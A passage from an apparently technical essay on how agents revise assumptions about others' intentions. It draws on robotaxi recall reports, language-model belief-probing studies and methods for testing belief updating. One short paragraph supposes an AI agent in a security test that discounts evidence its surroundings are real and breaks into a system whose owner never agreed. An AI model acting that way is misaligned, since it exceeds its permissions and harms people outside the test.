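The Zoox case is clearer and closely resembles the junction example. On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas collided with a car that had been creeping out of a driveway and then stopped. Nobody was injured. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi planned its path around that prediction and couldn't respond in time when it proved wrong.

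Whether an assumption is cautious depends on the plan that relies on it. At the junction, assuming "go" was cautious because it made the planner brake. In Las Vegas, assuming that the other driver would go led to a crash. The filing doesn't describe the path the robotaxi chose, but a planner that treats it as certain that another car will pull out may, for instance, steer toward the space that car is expected to leave. If the car then stops, that space stays occupied.

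The degree of confidence matters for the same reason. Suppose braking and crashing have the same costs as in the junction example, and steering around the other car leads to a crash if that car stops. If the planner gives "go" a probability of 0.8, steering has an expected cost of 20 and the planner brakes. At 0.995, the expected cost is 0.5 and the planner steers, even though "go" is the most likely intention in both cases.

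Zoox found in simulation that the problem occurred only above 40 miles per hour. A wrong assumption is harder to correct at higher speeds because a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed. The braking distance at 45 miles per hour is more than twice that at 30.

The self-driving company Avride used similar language about a different kind of error in an August 2026 filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026). It stated that its cars could make "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", such as changing lanes without leaving enough room for a vehicle alongside. NHTSA had opened an investigation that May, citing 21 incidents. Avride doesn't say in the filing whether its cars had mispredicted what the other drivers would do, so it is unclear whether this case belongs with the Zoox case. Avride restricted when its cars may move sideways, a remedy that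 can work whether or not the predictions were at fault.

### Waymo, 2025: a new predictor and an old rule

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and wait until the signals are off. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for school buses, then drove past them while the signals were still on.

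NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and this feature had run for some time without causing the problem. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September then changed how the cars predicted the intended behavior of other road users. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the path.

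The bus's flashing red lights and extended arm clearly showed that it was staying where it was and that other drivers should do the same. The car might have correctly inferred that the driver of another priority vehicle wanted to get past, but it still had to wait.

Waymo doesn't say whether the new method predicted other road users better or worse overall, but it could have been better and still caused this problem. Suppose the car moves out of the way whenever it estimates at least a 0.5 probability that it is an obstruction. If a new predictor raises the typical estimate beside a stopped bus from 0.45 to 0.55, its average accuracy may hardly change, but the car now drives off. Engineers who compare the two predictors only on recorded traffic might see nothing wrong.

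The main remedy changed the cars' decision-making rather than their predictions. The updated cars no longer prioritize moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. This resembles Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in that the correct action no longer depends on estimating what someone intends. Waymo installed the update on all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, 2025, and reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

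### School-bus incidents after the fix

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a further incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied. There was no crash.

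The car was apparently uncertain, so it stopped and asked, as many of the methods in earlier sections recommend, but the answer was wrong. How much the answer should have changed the car's belief depends on how reliable the assistants are. Suppose the car was 95 percent sure that the signals were active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 99 times out of 100. Bayes' rule still leaves a 16 percent chance that the signals are active after a "No", which is far too high to drive past children getting on a bus. The NTSB hasn't reported what the car believed before it asked, how it weighed the answer or why the assistant got it wrong, and its preliminary report doesn't give a probable cause.

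In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Schools in Austin had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta had recorded six.

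The explanation in the recall report may therefore be correct but incomplete. The changed predictor could have caused the early incidents, and something else, such as mistakes by remote assistants, could have caused many of the later ones. The update may also not have fully fixed the original problem. NHTSA intends to determine the causes, and until it does, I wouldn't treat the company's account as settled.

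### Other cases from 2026

Two Waymo recalls in November 2026 involved people who were deliberately controlling traffic. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that one concerned closed freeway lanes and the other manual traffic control. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the recalls covered all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet. Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. Its cars had also failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand, and the company did not yet have a remedy for this.

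In one freeway incident, police were driving slowly to hold back the traffic behind them, and a Waymo car tried to overtake them, briefly using the shoulder. The car may have mistaken the police for ordinary slow traffic, which a planner has reason to pass, and missed that they were trying to keep it behind them. But it may also have failed to recognize that the road was closed, in which case it made no particular assumption about the officers' intentions.

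On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation and noted that the crash happened during normal drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The car may have had no wrong belief about this particular child. If it made a mistake, the mistake may have been to drive as though nobody would come out from behind the SUV. Updating its assumptions faster after the child appeared would only partly make up for that.

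### How long a fleet keeps a wrong assumption

A car that fails to revise its assumption during one encounter will repeat the mistake in the next, until the company changes the software. The table groups the five recalls that clearly involved predictions according to their most likely fault, and shows how many days passed from the first known event until every affected vehicle had the fix.

| Case | Most likely fault | Days until all cars had the fix |
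|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn | Overconfidence, or a missing hypothesis | 33 |
| Cruise, articulated bus | Persistence after the evidence vanished | 2 |
| Waymo, towed truck | Missing hypothesis | 32 |
| Zoox, driveway | Overconfidence | 9 |
| Waymo, school buses | A predictor change that upset a later decision | 56 |

The school-bus problem probably took longest partly because it caused no collisions, which would have attracted attention immediately. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known event on September 22, but engineers identified the faulty behavior only in October, while studying why such events had become more common. The table also lists the school-bus remedy as complete on the date Waymo gave, although NHTSA is still asking whether it was adequate.

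Companies can reduce the risk from a fault before they have found its cause by keeping their cars out of the situations where it occurs, although this loses them business. Cruise stopped making left turns across oncoming traffic and shrank its operating area. Zoox stopped all its driverless cars, then let them return two days later to areas where they would stay below 40 miles per hour. Waymo currently handles closed freeway lanes by keeping its cars off freeways.

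Even two days is much longer than the few minutes between the collisions with the towed truck. To prevent the second collision, the first car would have had to warn others nearby about an object that moved unpredictably, or the company would have had to halt cars in the area immediately.

### A wrong assumption about the setting

An AI agent that works on computers could also hold on to an assumption despite evidence against it. Suppose a company tests an agent's security skills and tells it that everything it can reach is simulated, but has connected it to the internet by mistake. If the agent discounts signs that its surroundings are real, it may break into a system whose owner never agreed to take part. Its wrong assumption would be about the setting and its permissions there, not about what another agent intends. But as at the junction, pausing to check would do little harm, while carrying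 on could harm people outside the test.

### What the records leave out

These cases can't show how often automated driving systems act on wrong assumptions, because most of the recall reports give the number of failures but not the number of encounters that went well. Cruise's left-turn filing is an exception, reporting one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. One crash is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere between one in 22,000 turns and one in 4.9 million. Rivers notes that Waymo claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A fleet could have that record and still make every mistake described here, because the filings concern particular faults and not overall safety.

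Recall reports leave out the cases where a system revised an assumption in time. Thousands of drivers may have crept out of a driveway and stopped while a Zoox robotaxi adjusted its plan without trouble. The records also contain little about false alarms, because a car that brakes for a driver who was going to yield usually causes only a delay. A collection of crashes and violations will therefore make slow revision look like the more common fault, even if needless revision happens more often. Uber's one-second delay shows that engineers have to worry about both.

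Companies have to report certain crashes to NHTSA, but driving past a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't produce a crash report, so the agency learns of some failures only by chance or not at all. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's first school-bus investigation, lists media reports as what prompted it. Five weeks later, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cited the 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record drivers who ignore its stop arm. When a car misjudges a cyclist or a pedestrian and nobody is hurt, there is usually no such camera and no institution with a reason to count these incidents.

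Even detailed filings rarely show which hypotheses a system had and what probability it assigned to each. The NTSB's report on the Uber crash lists successive classifications and predicted paths, but not their probabilities. The recall reports include none of this, apart from an occasional word such as "confident". Classifying these cases therefore requires inferring the type of fault from short descriptions, most of them written by the company responsible. The same crash can occur whether the system lacked the correct hypothesis or assigned it an extremely low probability, and only the system's internal records could show which happened.

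## How to test whether an agent updates well

A tester who scripts the other driver knows that driver's intention at every step and can compare it with what the agent believes and does. Crash investigators, by contrast, rarely learn what a system believed about the other road user.

Task success is the simplest test, but it is weak evidence that an agent updates well. A planner that brakes for every car waiting at a junction will avoid the ones that pull out, even though it never revises its assumptions about what their drivers intend.

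### Succeeding with a wrong belief and failing with a right one

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against programs with fixed strategies. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, they probed its estimate of which kind of opponent it faced. Against an opponent that chose at random, the model's final estimate was correct only 26 percent of the time, yet it gave the best action an average probability of 87 percent. Defecting is the best response to a random player, and the model tended to defect when its estimate was uncertain.

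The same tendency hurt the model against tit-for-tat, where cooperation works better. In almost half of those rounds, the model's final guess about its opponent was wrong, and it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects. Testing only against the random opponent would not have revealed this problem.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found the opposite failure in versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. They trained simple statistical models, called probes, to extract an estimate of the opponent's strategy from the language model's internal activations. In about 95 percent of games, the best reply to that estimate would have earned more than the language model's own play. One cause was a bias toward whichever action was labeled "A". Such a model needs to choose actions better, and improving its beliefs about the opponent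 wouldn't help it much.

### Measuring the belief

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for weather forecasts that also works for beliefs about intentions:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t-y_t)^2$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the agent assigns to "yield" at step $t$, and $y_t$ is 1 if the driver intends to yield then and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A belief of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum if the driver intends to yield and 0.64 if not. An agent that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

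An agent is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies. For example, of the drivers it gives a 0.8 probability of yielding, 80 percent should yield. Calibration alone doesn't show that an agent updates. If 80 percent of all drivers yield, an agent that always answers 0.8 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. A planner that starts at 0.8, checks once whether the car slows and applies Bayes' rule moves to 0.94 if it does and 0.5 if it doesn't. This planner is also calibrated, but it scores about 0.118 because its beliefs distinguish some drivers from others.

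The Brier score can hide differences that matter for a decision. If a driver yields, predictions of 0.98 and 0.995 that the driver would yield differ by less than 0.0004 on this score, but the junction planner brakes at 0.98 and holds its speed at 0.995. The Brier score in effect averages over all decision thresholds. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), which is mainly about medical decisions, recommends scores that cover only the range of thresholds relevant to the decision.

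An agent can also update well and still reach a wrong belief because the evidence was misleading. If a driver who intends to yield fails to slow three times in a row, any sensible planner will expect "go". Das and Dube's model was given only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks exactly like a player that always defects. The tester should therefore also compare the agent's belief with the belief Bayes' rule would give on the same evidence.

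Sobotka and colleagues did this for each update separately, comparing the change in the logarithm of the model's odds with the change Bayes' rule required. At the junction, each slowing should multiply the odds on "yield" by four. An agent that only doubles them is treating the evidence as half as strong as it is. In the repeated games, Llama's internal beliefs at first moved by about the right amount, but later moved too little. By round 10, the correlation between actual and correct updates had fallen below half its initial value. The opponents in this test never switched. If opponents can switch, the correct update must also allow for that.

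### Measuring the revision

Five measures describe what an agent does about a switch:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection delay | Steps from the switch until the agent acts on it |
| Missed switch | A switch the agent hasn't acted on by a deadline set in advance |
| False alarm | A revision made although the intention hasn't changed |
| Recovery time | Steps from the switch until the agent performs as well as one told the new intention |
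| Loss | Extra cost compared with an agent told the truth throughout |

An average detection delay is misleading without the number of missed switches. Suppose one agent detects five easy switches after two steps each and misses five hard ones, while another detects the easy ones just as fast and the hard ones after ten steps. The average delay over detected switches is two steps for the first agent and six for the second, so the agent that missed half the switches looks better. Rana and colleagues treat the delay as infinite if the agent never responds, which counts the misses, but a single miss then makes the average infinite. A tester can instead report the median delay or the share of switches detected within each number of steps.

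A test that reports delay also has to report the false-alarm rate. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) points out that without a limit on false alarms, the way to minimize delay is to declare a change immediately. The standard approach, which *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reviews, is to fix a tolerable false-alarm rate and minimize the average delay subject to it. In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of its standard deviation at reading 500, and the detector detects the change 60 readings later. With a lower threshold, it would have detected the change sooner but raised a false alarm at reading 112.

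The loss combines the effects of a poor belief and a poor choice, but a tester can separate them. In the earlier junction calculation, with a probability of 0.8 on "yield", braking cost 1 and holding speed cost 20 on average. An agent that knew each driver's intention would brake only for those who are going, at an average cost of 0.2. A planner that has the correct belief but holds its speed loses 19.8 compared with that agent. Of this, 0.8 comes from uncertainty and 19 from choosing badly given its belief.

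*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the second part the belief-action gap. The researchers estimated it for gpt-oss-20b in a grid maze, where the agent had beliefs about its position, a key and a door. Letting the model reason before moving cut the gap from 0.467 to 0.268, on a scale inferred from the model's own choices. The loss from uncertainty rose from 0.214 to 0.314, so the total loss fell much less than the gap did. The method calculates losses from the agent's own belief, so an agent that is confidently wrong can have a gap of zero, and the tester still has to check whether the belief is true.

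### Why a test must state its costs

Suppose two agents each go through 100 episodes, and the other driver switches in 50 of them. Agent A misses 5 switches and raises 10 false alarms. Agent B misses 15 and raises 1.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 1 | 60 | 151 |
| Cost if a miss costs 1 and a false alarm 10 | 105 | 25 |

Ranking the two agents requires deciding how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. In this test, A does better whenever a miss is more than 0.9 times as bad as a false alarm.

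The ranking also depends on how common switches are. Assume that all the false alarms came in episodes without a switch, at most one in each. A then misses 10 percent of switches and raises a false alarm in 20 percent of the other episodes, while B's rates are 30 percent and 2 percent. In 1,000 encounters with only 20 switches, A would miss 2 and raise 196 false alarms, and B would miss 6 and raise about 20. With a penalty of 10 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, A's total is 216 and B's is 80, so B is better under the same penalties that favored A before. A miss would have to be about 44 times as bad as a false alarm for A to be better. It may be that bad at a junction where a miss means a crash, but probably not when a robot fetches the wrong ingredient.

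Testers therefore need to state how harmful they consider each kind of error and in what share of encounters they expect a switch. The test can include more switches than real life does, as long as the testers reweight the results. Fifty episodes of each kind also give only a rough estimate. B raised one false alarm in 50, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 10 percent.

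### A protocol that separates the faults

The tester first writes down the other agent's intention at every step, the deadline after which a switch in intention counts as missed, and the penalties. The test then has six parts, each of which isolates a different fault.

1. Matched episodes. The tester runs pairs that are identical up to a certain step, after which the driver switches in one and not in the other. This isolates the response to the switch. An agent that always changes its mind at step 20 would look like a fast detector if every test driver switched at step 19, but its false alarms in the matching episodes would expose it.
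2. A control of equal length. The episode has as many steps or messages as the one with the switch, and information arrives at the same pace, but nothing changes. If the agent does badly here too, the fault lies in handling long interactions. Zhang and colleagues used a control of matching length for this purpose, though theirs gave the whole request at the start.
3. The true intention supplied. The tester tells the agent what the other agent currently intends. Errors that remain come from planning or acting. Some of the improvement may come from the reminder itself, so the tester should also supply wrong intentions, much as *Beyond Successful Play* compared correct beliefs with ones from other matches.
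4. Unlisted intentions. The driver does something outside the agent's list, such as rolling forward while looking at a phone. This isolates the missing hypothesis. The agent should earn credit for losing confidence and acting cautiously, since it can't name the intention. A language model has no fixed list, so the tester can only choose something the model is unlikely to consider.
5. An adversary who times the switch. Someone who knows how the agent updates chooses the worst moment. This exposes confidence that builds up without limit, as it does in a junction planner that makes no allowance for switches. If most test switches come early, the average delay hides this fault. Change-detection theory often scores the worst average delay over all possible switch times for the same reason.
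6. Closed-loop runs. The other driver reacts to the car. This isolates errors that appear only when the agent influences the behavior it is trying to interpret, for example when its own braking persuades a yielding driver to go.

Matching episodes is harder in a closed loop, because two agents that act differently will soon face different situations. The tester can't hold the driver's movements fixed, but can give the driver the same decision rule and the same sequence of random numbers when testing each agent.

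Suppose an agent handles 95 percent of short episodes well, 90 percent of long ones in which the other agent's intention stays the same, and 60 percent of long ones in which it changes. If the tester tells the agent the current intention in the last group, the agent handles 85 percent well. Length accounts for 5 of the 35 points lost, and failing to infer the new intention accounts for about 25. The other 5 may come from poor planning, or from old evidence that still interferes when the agent knows the current intention.

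### Whether the agent acts on the belief it states

A planner with an explicit belief is fairly easy to check. An engineer can change the stored probability that the other agent will yield from 0.995 to 0.98 and see whether the car brakes. A language model has no such number, so testers usually ask it what the other agent intends, but its answer may not match the assumption that guides its action.

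In four of the five comparisons that Sobotka and colleagues made, the models' stated beliefs were less accurate than the estimates that probes extracted from their activations. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still tried to move into it.

People don't always act on their stated beliefs either. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 games with three actions each and state what they expected their opponents to do. In almost half the games, people didn't choose the best response to their own stated beliefs. Rey-Biel, in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found more consistency in ten other games, where 67.2 percent of actions were best responses to the stated belief, compared with about a third expected from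 random choice. A mismatch therefore doesn't show that an agent has no beliefs, and how often mismatches occur depends partly on the game.

The timing of belief changes gives some evidence about whether they drive an agent's actions. In Das and Dube's prisoner's dilemma games, changes in the model's belief about its opponent tended to come before changes in its preferred action. Okcu and colleagues found little such connection in a maze task. Only 14 of the 682 changes in the model's preferred action came with a change in whether any of its reports about the maze were correct. The tasks may explain the difference, since the prisoner's dilemma player had to infer its opponent's strategy, while the maze was fully visible and left the model less to find out.

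Even a belief that reliably changes before the action does might not cause the action, so the tester has to intervene, for example by editing the text the model is reasoning from. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that action every time if its confidence in the action it eventually took was below 70 percent, and in 62.5 percent of cases if its confidence was at least 95 percent. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6 percent of cases. But the inserted sentence recommended an action, so the model may have just followed the advice. To test the belief, the tester should change only the statement about the other agent, for instance from "the driver is yielding" to "the driver is pulling out", and let the model choose the action.

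The other way is to edit the activations. Sobotka and colleagues did this to change the models' belief about the opponent, and the models' play in the repeated games moved in the expected direction in around 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. Okcu and colleagues edited activations to promote a particular action, and the models took that action in 3.6 percent of cases, the same as with a random edit of equal size. The models in both studies could still be using their beliefs, because a model may store the same information in several places, so that changing one has little effect.

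I think stated beliefs are useful for finding out why an agent failed, but a tester should measure detection delays and false alarms from the agent's actions. Most of these experiments used fairly small models because the researchers needed access to the activations. Sobotka and colleagues found that the gap between belief and action largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini in two-action games, then reopened when they added a third action.

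### What each kind of evidence can establish

No single method can carry out the whole protocol on real people in real conditions.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | What must happen if the assumptions hold | Whether they hold for a given agent |
| Games | Exact delays, false alarms and belief errors | Whether the results carry over to short, messy encounters |
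| Robot studies | How methods work with real bodies and movements | How people behave when they change goals on their own |
| Simulated users | The effect of many controlled changes | Whether real users behave the same way |
| Traffic recordings | What people did on real roads | What they intended, and how they would have reacted to a different action |
| Incident reports | That a fault occurred in use, and what harm it did | How common it is, and usually what the system believed |

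These kinds of evidence sometimes seem to conflict because they rest on different assumptions. Albrecht and colleagues proved that a Bayesian planner's predictions become accurate if the other agent's type is fixed and is on the planner's list of possible types. Das and Dube found that their model rarely recovered once it had settled on a wrong answer about its opponent. In 94.6 percent of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with a wrong answer, the model had held the right one earlier in its reasoning. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't apply to an agent that abandons a correct belief without new evidence.

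Tests with simulated users can overstate how well an assistant does with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same assistant succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users, which were more cooperative and gave more information at once. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who volunteers a phone number before the assistant asks for it, which removes the step the task was meant to test.

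However, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made an assistant look better than it was on moderately difficult retail tasks and worse on hard ones. The assistant's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulation may therefore bias results in either direction. Neither study set out to test users who change their minds, so the size of the bias for them is unknown. Zhou and colleagues recommend a sensible compromise, which is to run the full test with simulated users and repeat a smaller part with people.

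People and automatic checks can disagree about whether a conversation succeeded. In Zhou and colleagues' study, of the conversations that failed the automatic check, people judged 70.6 percent successful. Of those that passed, people judged 33 percent unsuccessful or only partly successful. The people aren't necessarily right, since a customer can't always see whether the assistant changed the correct booking.

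In traffic research, Tran and colleagues found no significant relationship between driving quality and errors in forecasting other road users' behavior on recorded scenes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between driving performance in simulation and a newer open-loop score, which uses recorded scenes to rate the car's own plan, rather than its forecasts, on collisions, staying on the road and progress. This result rests on only eight driving systems, so the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.5.

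Researchers also use "closed-loop" in different senses. Bouzidi and colleagues apply it to simulations in which the other road users couldn't react to the car. Such a test can show how a planner handles the results of its own earlier decisions, but it can't include the sixth part of the protocol.

Different kinds of evidence can also mislead when they agree. Incident reports and most tests with simulated users both reveal missed switches more easily than false alarms, so a designer who relied on them could choose agent A for a setting where switches are rare and agent B would do less harm.
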